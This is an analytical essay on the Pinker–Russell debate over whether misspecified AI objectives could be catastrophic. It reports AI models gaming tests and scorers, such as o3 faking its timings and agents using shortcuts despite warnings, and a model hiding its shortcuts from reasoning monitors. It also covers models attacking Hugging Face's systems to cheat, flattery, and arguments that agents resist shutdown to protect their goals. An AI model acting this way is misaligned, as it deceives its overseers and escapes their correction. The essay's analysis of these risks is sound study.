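Russell never gave Pinker an example of a machine with several sensible goals that still does something terrible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a machine with two such goals. An electricity company uses an AI agent to maintain the software that runs its grid. The agent is scored on the number of outages and on whether the software passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and triggers a protective shutdown. The agent loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator so that the software still passes. The company now has fewer outages but a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

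Once somebody has thought of this plan, the company can add a goal that rules it out. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such plans to exclude in advance, and they try to measure the difficulty. They ask how much information about people's real preferences a fixed objective must contain before a highly capable machine can maximize it without catastrophe. Their answer is at least

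*D* ÷ *p* bits.

Here *p* is the highest chance that any particular future is within the machine's reach. *D* measures how far the acceptable level of value lies above the level the machine would produce with an arbitrary objective. Dividing by *p* matters because specifying one good future is little use when it may be unattainable, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives.

How alarming this is depends on the numbers. Suppose that *p* is one in a million, that anything below 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1 counts as a catastrophe, and that the level for an arbitrary objective is 0.01. *D* is then about 2.3 bits, and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or roughly 300 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. Marklund and colleagues get far larger figures by assuming that it might take terabytes to specify one acceptable future and that the designer would need millions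 or billions of such futures. Because the theorem gives only a minimum, a small figure wouldn't prove that an objective was safe. But the theorem can't show that the task is hopeless without a further assumption about how rare good futures are.

The theorem also assumes that the value of one future provides no information about the value of any other. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who would hate an orange sky would probably hate a purple one too. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar futures with the same value and argue that the required information would still be enormous, but their argument covers only the special case in which the futures in each group are either all within reach or all out of reach. Much of the disagreement between Pinker and Russell is about how far a machine can generalize from a modest number of human judgments,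 and the theorem mostly assumes an answer to that question.

Its results on limited optimization are more encouraging for Pinker. Under mild conditions, even an objective with very little information about people's preferences can leave them better off if the machine optimizes it only gently. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". Developers already do something similar when they keep a trained model close to an earlier version or stop its training early. But a company that limits its machine this way also gives up some of what the machine could do for it.

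### What "intelligent" means

These theorems assume only that a machine is good at raising its score, so they don't depend on a definition of intelligence. Russell made the same limited assumption when he replaced the word "intelligence" with "superoptimizer". The dispute is about more than that word, though, because Pinker, Brooks and others suspect that a machine can't become extremely good at getting things done in a human world without also learning what people mean.

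In 2019, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a broader objection than Brooks's in a *New York Times* essay that discussed *Human Compatible*. She argued that human intelligence is an integrated whole, and that common sense and values can't simply be separated from skill at reaching goals. In a 2024 talk, she argued against what she called the "dumb superintelligence" myth.

Russell replied to Brooks that a machine can understand the trouble it causes even if its objective doesn't take that trouble into account. He compared this to a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver.

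People also often game a measure even when they understand its purpose. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. The admissions officers presumably had plenty of common sense and must have known that ratings are supposed to reward good universities.

Still, Brooks and Mitchell have a better point than Russell's reply allows. If a machine understands people well, its designers can use that understanding to define the objective. If they can get the machine to avoid changes that people would hate, they don't have to list the color of the sky, because the machine can work out that people would hate an orange one. Russell can hardly object, since his assistance games rely on machines learning what people want. But Mitchell thinks a machine that became generally intelligent would acquire common sense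 and values along the way, while Russell thinks designers have to build the connection between what a machine knows about people and what it does.

Russell had defended crude objectives as test cases by comparing them to the theory that G. E. Moore attacked, that only pleasure is good in itself. In a related argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and to say whether it would be better for the beautiful one to exist. Saying that nobody was planning a heap of filth would not have answered Moore, and Russell thought the happiness machine likewise couldn't be dismissed by saying that nobody would build it.

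The comparison is fair, but it only partly helps Russell. The theory Moore attacked had serious defenders, whereas Pinker doubted that any AI researcher needed a warning against a machine that only maximized happiness. Moore's remedy was also to add more goals. He thought affection between people and the enjoyment of beauty were among the greatest goods, and that no single quantity such as pleasure could stand in for them. Russell's argument also requires that a longer list of goals would fail, which the example of the happiness machine can't show.

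### Models that know better

In 2020 there was little evidence on whether understanding would make machines behave well, because the machines that gamed their scores understood so little. One well-known program, which had no concept of a race, learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles to collect power-ups instead of finishing. Language models provide a much better test because they can explain what a user wants, often in detail.

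*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, describes a test in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scoring software had already calculated. The code also disabled the feature the scorer used to measure running time, so the program seemed almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted.

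METR also added instructions to another task and ran each version 20 times. The counts below come from the results reprinted in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026).

| Instruction added | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

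With so few runs, the differences between the rows mean little, but the instructions barely reduced the cheating. The user had in effect added another goal in plain English, and o3 usually cheated even though it could understand that goal. METR also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for scoring well, and it knows of only one who cheated in this way.

The task in the table isn't typical. On a larger set of tasks, METR found cheating in only 0.7 percent of runs. The rate was more than 43 times higher on a smaller set of research tasks, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring program on those tasks. METR also acknowledges that models may treat a test as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

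*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured the same gap in seven AI agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each agent had to build a model to make predictions from a table of data, and each task contained a shortcut that the agent was free to ignore. In one task, rows from the same source, such as a single device, appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could score well on the public test by looking up a source's earlier values instead of predicting new ones, but this method was useless for sources it had never seen. The researchers detected use of the shortcut with a hidden test that contained only new sources.

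The agents cheated in 57.1 percent of all runs. In half of the runs, the prompt asked only for a good score, so cheating was arguably consistent with the instructions. In the other half, the prompt warned against such shortcuts, and the rate was still 54.0 percent. With the warning, GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1 to 59.4 percent.

Prasad and colleagues also looked for signs that the agents knew what they were doing. In the runs that both of their AI judges classed as cheating, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem at least 88 percent of the time, often by naming the shortcut or questioning the method. The seventh, Kimi K2.5, showed no awareness in 47.1 percent of its cheating runs. Agents that noticed a shortcut didn't always recognize it as wrong, though. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy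 in most of its cheating runs.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated what a model knows from what guides its behavior. They used versions of o3 from partway through a training run that aimed only at capability, with no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which OpenAI's leadership valued honesty but the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

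A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. It mostly followed the grader's preferences over those of the company's leadership, even though it had learned both. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the model came to depend more on the grader as training went on. Højmark and colleagues studied unfinished models, so their figures don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

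These results are evidence against the view that understanding is enough. Brooks was right that a machine clever enough to subvert a test would tend to know that it was causing a problem, but knowing this often didn't stop the models. Pinker had said that AI which avoids such idiocies "is just AI", yet several leading companies have sold AI that doesn't reliably avoid them. Russell can fairly say that the models behave as he predicted, by satisfying the measure at the expense of what people meant. But the results don't show that the models are maximizing a fixed objective, because what a model learns to pursue in training may differ from the score its developers used.

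Pinker can point out that the models don't fail the way the famous stories suggest. A language model told to kill the light will not try to use a gun, and nobody had to give it a list of everything people value. The evidence also doesn't show that cheating always increases with ability. Rogero describes three comparisons. In two of them, more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's models in one and Anthropic's in the other. In the third, more capable models cheated less.

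In 2025 METR considered the cheating relatively benign, because the resulting code usually failed in ways users could easily notice. It became harder to call the cheating benign in July 2026, when, as Rogero reports, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on tests they had been set. The scores on those tests presumably did not depend on whether Hugging Face's computers stayed secure.

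## Whether engineers would catch a wrong objective in time

METR and other evaluators mostly caught models cheating on tests, where the cheating did little harm. Pinker expects engineers to go on catching such faults early. In the passage that Popular Science printed in 2018, he wrote that people develop AI incrementally, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it for safety, like any other technology. In support, he quoted Russell's remark, which he used again in the podcast, that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" because that is what building a bridge means to them. According to Pinker, Russell had made the same point about AI, that if it is beneficial and not dangerous it is just AI.

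Russell almost certainly meant this as a complaint. The interview that Pinker cited for it was probably *Science*'s *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer* (2015), whose introduction says that Russell had joined a research center in Cambridge to work on "risks that could lead to human extinction". In his 2014 reply to Lanier, he had made a similar comparison with nuclear fusion, where containing the reaction is an intrinsic part of the research. He wanted AI researchers to treat human values the same way and thought they weren't doing so. In January 2015 he drafted an open letter, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), which said: "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Thousands of people signed it. The letter would have been unnecessary if AI researchers already took that goal for granted, as civil engineers do when they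 build bridges to stay up.

### The list of skeptics

*Enlightenment Now* also listed Russell among AI experts who were "publicly skeptical" that advanced AI threatened an existential catastrophe. Torres published a long critique of the chapter later in 2018. *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, a shorter critique Torres published in *Salon* in January 2019, compared the listing to calling Darwin a creationist. Russell told Torres by email that he had seen the passage and agreed it was "an incorrect characterization".

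In the email on Why Evolution Is True, Pinker based his defense on Russell's five reasons for optimism. They match those in a short text by Russell that Edge published in 2015. Russell wrote there that machines can learn from an enormous record of what people do and how others judge it, that they can share what they learn, and that companies have solid economic incentives to get values right. He also wrote that human values don't seem intrinsically harder to learn than the rest of the world, and that a cautious machine with an open mind about what people want would consult them before doing anything serious.

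These are reasons to think that researchers can solve the problem, and Russell gave them to argue for working on it. The same text warns that machines more capable than people, with values that don't match ours, could cause "species-ending problems". Pinker was wrong to list Russell as a skeptic, because someone can expect a problem to be solved without doubting that it exists. But Russell's optimism was real. In 2020 he said he did not find it particularly plausible that AI would destroy us, a milder view than Torres suggested by describing him as one of the most prominent experts warning of humanity's "total annihilation".

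The dispute was also personal. *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (Haggstrom, 2019), published two days after the *Salon* article, recalls an October 2017 panel in Brussels at which Pinker repeated an objection that Haggstrom had tried to answer minutes earlier. Neither man was neutral. Haggstrom had written a paper with Torres, and Pinker wrote that his own book posed an existential threat to Torres's career.

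Russell's third reason comes closest to Pinker's view. Russell told Quanta Magazine that people would stop buying domestic robots after one or two had put the cat in the oven, so manufacturers had a huge incentive to prevent it. Garfinkel, Narayanan and Kapoor later based their arguments on this kind of pressure. But Russell was unsure that it would be enough. He asked whether a much more intelligent system would still behave well with values that were good enough for housework, or whether it would need better ones, and said, "I don't know the answer yet."

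### How engineers make bridges safe

Civil engineers can take safety for granted in conversation because they have methods for achieving it. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes how they turn a design into a computer model, test it under many plausible conditions and add a safety factor, such as requiring three times the strength the calculation calls for. This works well for steel beams, because the manufacturer can usually say how much their strength varies. It works less well for oscillations, in which a bridge's own motion changes the forces on it. An AI system that learns from people while influencing them probably involves feedback that is even harder to analyze.

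The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in November 1940, four months after it opened, because its engineers had overlooked a way it could fail. They designed it to withstand the steady pressure of far stronger winds, but hadn't considered that a moderate wind could make the deck twist until it broke apart. Designers of long bridges have since tested models in wind tunnels, and bridges stay up today partly because engineers learned from earlier collapses.

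Safety factors have no obvious equivalent for a machine's objective. Tripling the strength of a beam gives some protection against errors in the calculation. Tripling the weight on every goal in an objective, however, leaves the machine's ranking of outcomes unchanged, and anything the designer left out still has no weight. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes a similar point about engineering in general, that safety factors come from a long history of failures and don't cover a variable that somebody excluded before the analysis began.

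Some people who know AI well also doubt that the field has the habits Pinker attributes to it. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with signatories of the letter that asked for a six-month pause. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told the interviewer that civil engineers with a new kind of bridge "won't just build a bridge and let the public try it". The roboticist Alan Winfield asked what would happen if railways adopted the motto "Move fast and break things". Because the interviewees had all signed the letter, they don't represent the whole field. But Gary Marcus, who had been Pinker's ally in the arguments over neural networks, also thought that AI needed better engineering practice when he wrote *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), before the letter existed. The practices he had in mind included old techniques such as building in redundancy and specifying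 tolerances.

### What testing can find

Pinker told Russell that engineers should "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control over anything. Russell answered that they can't do this reliably even for ordinary software and hardware. He said Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault in the multiplication circuit.

The fault was in how Intel's chip did division. The chip looked up intermediate values in a table, and five entries were missing, so a few divisions came out slightly wrong. In 1994, when the chip had been on sale for more than a year, Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, traced an error in his work on prime numbers to it. Intel had already found the fault that summer but had not told its customers. It eventually offered to replace the chips, at a cost of $475 million.

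Russell's slip doesn't affect his argument, and the numbers support it. By Intel's estimate, the fault affected about one in nine billion random divisions. A billion random tests would therefore have had roughly a 90 percent chance of missing it, and Intel would have needed about 27 billion for a 95 percent chance of finding it. Such a rare fault hardly mattered to most customers. It would matter a great deal if a program earned a higher score whenever a division came out wrong, because an optimizer would search for the affected numbers and use them repeatedly. How often a fault appears in random tests may therefore be a poor guide to how often a machine will find it by searching.

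Russell preferred formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a design is correct for every input. He said this would have exposed the Pentium fault, and chipmakers took it more seriously afterward. But a proof needs an exact definition of correctness. Division has one, but Russell wanted to verify that a machine and the world together would develop in ways "that we are certain to be pleased about".

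Russell described a partial solution to Quanta Magazine in 2015. Engineers can prove that an air traffic control program prevents collisions without predicting every flight. They assume only that airplanes accelerate within certain limits, and the proof holds for any airplane that stays within them. Russell acknowledged that the method gets harder when a program can rewrite itself, since Alan Turing had shown that no general procedure can determine what every possible program will do.

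In the same interview, Russell said that a machine might miss some "bits and pieces" of human values, but that if it had the basics right, researchers should be able to show that "it cannot be very harmful". By 2020 he was more worried about small omissions, and told Pinker that a machine would typically push whatever its makers left out to an extreme. If his earlier view is right, engineers have a manageable job, because they only need to prove that the machine respects a few essentials. His later view implies that they have to prove something about everything people care about, which nobody knows how to write down.

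Pinker could reasonably reply that real engineers release a product to a few customers, watch what happens and expand gradually, rather than relying on proofs or on simulating the whole world. The makers of most software find their mistakes this way, though it means they do some of their testing on the public.

### Fukushima and the culture of safety

Pinker wrote that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would take care of AI's serious risks. In the extract from *Human Compatible*, Russell replied that the same culture had produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and runaway global warming. He also wrote that between 1991 and 2010 the nuclear industry added new capacity at about a tenth of the rate in the years just before Chernobyl, a more careful version of the figure he exaggerated in the podcast.

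Pinker blamed the reaction to nuclear accidents more than the accidents themselves. He told Russell that Three Mile Island killed nobody and that the deaths at Fukushima came from a botched evacuation. Russell singled out Fukushima because Japan's nuclear industry was sophisticated and concerned about safety but failed anyway, whereas people could blame Chernobyl on Soviet corner-cutting. He thought voters in Germany and elsewhere could therefore argue that running reactors safely was possible in theory but that people couldn't manage it in practice.

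In 2008 TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 meters could reach the site, which it had prepared for waves of less than 6 meters. It ordered more study, but had built no new defenses when a wave of about 14 meters arrived in March 2011. The company's engineers had asked and answered the kind of question that Russell wants AI researchers to ask, but the people in charge did not act on the answer in time.

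Pinker is probably right that the retreat from nuclear power led to more deaths than the accidents did, because countries burned more coal and gas instead. That argument depends on being able to compare the deaths on both sides, which was possible because even the worst reactor accident had a limited reach. Russell worries that an AI accident might have no such limit, and the record of nuclear power provides little evidence about that.

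### Feeds that optimized clicks

Russell's main example of a wrong objective already in use is social media. He told Pinker that the programs that choose what people see are very simple and "don't know that human beings exist at all", yet they affect billions of people. He then described an exchange on Facebook with Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who directed AI research at the company. According to Russell, LeCun said there was no real risk, because only a very stupid person would give a powerful system the wrong objective and then use it worldwide. Russell asked if he meant an objective like click-through, the rate at which people click on what they see. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped using click-through years ago because it was the incorrect objective.

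The podcast includes only Russell's account of this conversation, which he gave in his closing statement, when Pinker could no longer reply. If his account is accurate, it is a good answer to the claim that competent companies wouldn't deploy a wrong objective. But LeCun's side also has some merit, since Facebook did notice the mistake and change the objective.

The replacement went wrong too. *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), in the *Washington Post*, reported that from 2017 Facebook's ranking gave an emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. The company wanted to favor posts that people cared about. By 2019 its data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation, but Facebook reduced the angry reaction's weight in stages and cut it to zero only in September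 2020. So engineers found the error, but the company fully corrected it only about three years after introducing the weight.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the gap between optimizing for engagement and giving users what they say they want. In February 2023 they showed about 800 American Twitter users both the posts that the platform's algorithm had picked for them and the latest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62 percent of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the latest posts, and 46 percent expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 38 percent. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's picks overall, but they did not prefer its political picks, which also made them feel worse about their political opponents.

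Twitter's objective was wrong by its own users' standards. The team then tried the obvious correction, ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced the anger but tended to remove posts from the other side, so it might reinforce echo chambers.

Russell also makes a stronger claim in the extract from his book, where he writes that social media algorithms learn to raise click-through "by manipulating human preferences", with disastrous consequences for democracy. To learn this, a program needs an objective that is not only wrong but also counts later clicks. Suppose a feed can show a calm story, which a user clicks 10 percent of the time, or an angry one, which she clicks only 8 percent of the time but which makes her click 12 percent of the time on everything afterward. A program that maximizes the next click will show the calm story, but one that maximizes clicks over ten stories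 will start with the angry one, because that raises the expected total from 1 click to 0.08 + 9 × 0.12 = 1.16. The first program gains nothing by changing her, though it might still change people by accident.

The largest experiments on whether feeds change people's politics went against Russell. During the 2020 American election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics alter the feeds of consenting users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month experiment that replaced the usual ranking with the newest posts first, with more than 20,000 participants on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mixture of content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. *Like-minded sources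 on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users that cut the content they saw from like-minded sources by roughly a third. This had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the algorithms greatly change voters, but they have limits. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Facebook had adopted emergency measures around the election that reduced untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed, so the comparison was not with the algorithm as it usually ran. Participants had also been using the platforms for years, and three months without the ranking might not reverse its earlier effects.

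Two later studies of X (formerly Twitter) found that its feed affected users' political attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 people for ten days. Their feelings toward the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on some issues, but those who switched away from it did not move back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off.

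The last result helps Russell most because it suggests that turning off a feed may not undo its effects, which could also explain why Meta's experiments found so little. But the effects are modest, and none of these studies shows that a feed selected posts *because* they would make people easier to predict. The evidence supports Russell's claim that companies deployed wrong objectives on a global scale, but it doesn't yet support calling the effects "disastrous".

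### A warning that people ignored

The difficulty is different in Russell's other real case, the fossil fuel industry, because people identified the error long ago. Russell told Pinker that a company also shapes its employees' preferences through their roles, so what they individually want for the future hardly affects what the company does.

Pinker's simpler explanation, that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage, fits the history of smog better. Oil companies and carmakers had strong interests there too, yet the United States required cleaner exhausts once smog was making enough voters cough. Carbon dioxide is invisible, its harm comes decades later, and much of that harm falls on other countries. On this account, customers as well as companies preferred to put off paying, and the human race was not outwitted by anyone.

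Which explanation is right matters little for the question of catching mistakes. In 2018 Pinker wrote that climate change was unsolved but solvable, and that the world was emitting less carbon dioxide per dollar of output. But total emissions from fossil fuels have risen since. People can keep pursuing a wrong objective for generations after discovering that it is wrong if enough of them profit from it. Companies that earn money from a flawed AI system would also be tempted to keep using it, as Facebook's slowness to stop boosting posts that drew angry-face reactions suggests.

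### Recent errors in AI development

AI companies have corrected some errors much faster. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. The new model did well in the company's standard tests, and people in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

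Pinker can cite how quickly the update was withdrawn. But the episode somewhat weakens his argument about multiple goals, because adding a sensible-sounding goal caused the problem. It also shows how testing fails when the tests overlook the same things the designers did. The new objective included users' approval, which the trial also measured, so the update was bound to look good in the trial. The testers who sensed a problem were using their own judgment of what an assistant should be like, which nobody had turned into a score.

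*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training error that was harder to notice. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to monitor the model's behavior. In one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this written reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

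Google evidently had another way to detect the shortcuts, since it could not have published the second figure otherwise. The company cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Users noticed the flattery at once, but an error like this misplaced penalty is worse in one respect because it damages a means of noticing errors.

The best example in Pinker's favor came in September 2026, when OpenAI called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized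 to do. OpenAI held it back despite strong commercial reasons to release it. Pinker said engineers would do this, but OpenAI needed tests for deception to do it, and people who worried about scenarios he found preposterous had long been asking for such tests.

These errors came to light at very different stages:

| Error | When the makers acted |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra's failures in alignment tests | Before release |
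| Google's misplaced penalty | During development |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Three days after release |
| The Pentium's faulty division | More than a year after release |
| Facebook's extra weight for angry reactions | About three years after introducing it |

Engineers may also catch an error before release but after it has done harm. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they were apparently trying to cheat on tests. Pinker advises testing a system before giving it control, but this is safe only if the test is contained, and engineers may have to keep a sufficiently capable model from taking control during the test.

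### Errors that nobody could correct

People were able to correct every error in the table. The table could hardly include an error that left people unable to respond, because nobody would be in a position to record it. The table therefore shows that engineers are good at repairing errors, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they would prevent an error that couldn't be repaired.

Suppose each new generation of powerful models has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a fatal flaw that its makers' tests miss. The chance of avoiding disaster for a hundred generations is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90 percent, so a clean record that long is almost as likely with this risk as with none. But no bridge builder would accept the remaining chance of disaster, nearly 10 percent. If the errors were recoverable, the same failure rate would be excellent, because the makers would expect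 to fix one serious fault in a thousand generations.

*Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it, and that well-qualified commentators on AI keep forgetting this. Pinker has considered the principle, since his killer gerbils are an objection to it, but he tends to treat uncertainty about advanced AI as a reason for calm. He told Russell that fears should take into account "our own ignorance of the future".

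*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that the less people trust their models, the higher they should put the risk of ruin. Suppose an engineer's best estimate is that a system is safe by a margin of four units, and that errors in such estimates follow a bell curve. If the typical error is one unit, the chance of ruin is about 0.003 percent. If it is two units, the chance is about 2.3 percent, some 700 times higher, even though the best estimate is the same.

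The paper used this reasoning against genetically modified crops. Pinker cited those crops to Russell as a technology that worst-case fears had kept from people who needed it, and decades of growing them have not brought ruin. His example is a fair warning that arguments from uncertainty alone can make almost any new technology look intolerable. To single out AI, Russell needs a specific reason to think that its errors might be impossible to correct, such as the possibility that a system would resist correction or hide its errors. Modified crops do not resist being dug up, and the Pentium did not hide its division errors from Nicely.

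## Whether any goal gives a machine reason to protect itself

Russell argues that a machine might resist correction because almost any objective, however harmless, is easier to achieve if the machine stays switched on. In the extract from *Human Compatible*, he writes that a machine will avoid death, although death isn't bad for it in itself, because "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead." Pinker told him in the podcast that this argument was fallacious.

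### How an errand leads to self-protection

Russell's usual example is a robot that someone sends to fetch coffee. Its *final goal*, the thing its objective scores for its own sake, is that the coffee arrives. Staying switched on is an *instrumental subgoal*, something it pursues only because it helps with the coffee. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The robot's objective counts only whether the coffee arrives.
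2. The robot can predict that the coffee won't arrive if someone switches it off on the way.
3. It can do something that makes a shutdown less likely.
4. By its own objective, doing this gains more than it costs.
5. So the best plan for fetching coffee includes doing it.

Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 100 points and there is a 1 percent chance that the owner will switch the robot off before it gets back. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 99 points. If it can disable the switch without losing any points, its expected score is 100, so it disables the switch. The calculation doesn't include any fear of death. If a second robot were certain to deliver the coffee, the first would gain nothing by staying on and would have no reason to resist, unless it also valued its own existence.

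Russell credits the argument to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose paper *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) appeared in conference proceedings in 2008. In a talk that March, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro illustrated it with a seemingly harmless machine, a robot that plays chess. He argued that the robot can't win games while it is off, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it. It will also try to acquire more computing power, energy and matter, because these would help it win more games, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts in the process. He said that without very careful design it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

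Omohundro also argued that such a machine will protect its objective from changes. If an arsonist persuaded a book-loving machine to adopt the goal of burning books, it would then destroy what it now values, so it has a reason to prevent the change. This matters for Pinker's account of engineers who keep adjusting their products, because a machine that protects its objective would resist correction even if nobody meant to switch it off.

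Omohundro's argument assumes that advanced machines will come to behave like the rational agents of economic theory, with consistent preferences and a utility function. He expects this because inconsistent preferences waste resources. He calls the resulting tendencies "drives" and says they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012) gave the general idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals.

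Russell sometimes goes further, as in the extract, where he writes that a machine will acquire aims such as self-preservation as subgoals of any objective people build in. That claim is too strong, because a machine whose objective is to be off by midnight has no reason to stay on after that. In the off-switch game, from Russell's own work, the robot also leaves its switch alone while it is unsure what its owner wants. Omohundro's version is easier to defend because it allows for designers who counteract the drives.

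### The iPhone, the bee and the customer

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Pinker rejected the argument that a machine with any goal has to maximize its own survival at all costs because it can't achieve the goal if it doesn't exist. He replied that not all complex systems work toward their own survival. His iPhone, for example, does nothing to stop him from dropping it in a toilet or letting its battery run down. He said someone could program a phone to whine, cry and refuse orders as its power ran low, but people wouldn't buy it.

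His other example was the honeybee, which dies after stinging someone because its barbed stinger tears loose as it escapes. Evolution has shaped the bee to protect the colony rather than itself. Pinker concluded that an intelligent system need not, "by definition", maximize its own power or survival.

Pinker's examples show that not every complex or intelligent system preserves itself. But Russell's argument is about systems that plan. An iPhone is complex, but it doesn't predict what will happen if it falls in the toilet or search for ways to stay dry. The second step of Russell's argument therefore doesn't apply to it, and its passivity is no evidence about a machine that does plan.

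The bee is an even weaker counterexample, because its behavior is what the argument would predict. If we treat the colony's survival as the bee's final goal, the bee's own survival is useful only as long as it helps the colony. A bee generally avoids danger, but it gives up its life when stinging an intruder does the colony more good. The coffee robot would likewise sacrifice itself if that got the coffee delivered. Pinker's bee does refute the phrase "at all costs", but self-preservation can be an instrumental subgoal without overriding everything else.

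Pinker's remark about customers is his best reply, because it concerns machines that companies would sell. People buy machines that protect themselves in some ways. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger before its battery runs out and stops at the top of the stairs. Its designers made it do this because it helps the owner. Nobody wants a vacuum cleaner that protects itself from its owner, but the coffee robot's objective gives it the same reason to avoid being switched off by its owner as to avoid a flat battery, since either would keep it from getting the coffee.

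The customers in Pinker's argument would reject a machine that visibly fought them, but that protects us only from resistance they can see. The machine's makers would presumably try to train the behavior away, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that this may not be enough. Seeking power often leads to results that earn reward, so punishing the cases people notice could teach a system to seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching closely.

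### A panel in Brussels

Pinker had come across the distinction between final and instrumental goals well before the podcast. On 19 October 2017 he was the main speaker at a European Parliament event on whether optimism about AI is rational. STOA (2017), the Parliament's body for assessing new technology, reported that his lecture used long-term measures of well-being to argue that humanity was making progress. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström took part in the panel discussion that followed.

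Häggström (2017) described their exchange in a blog post four days later. He writes that he sketched how self-preservation could emerge in a sufficiently intelligent machine without anyone programming it. About twenty minutes later, Pinker asked why anyone would be so stupid as to program a machine to preserve itself at all costs. Häggström says this "annoyed me slightly", which is understandable if his account is accurate, because he had already said that programmers wouldn't need to install a survival instinct.

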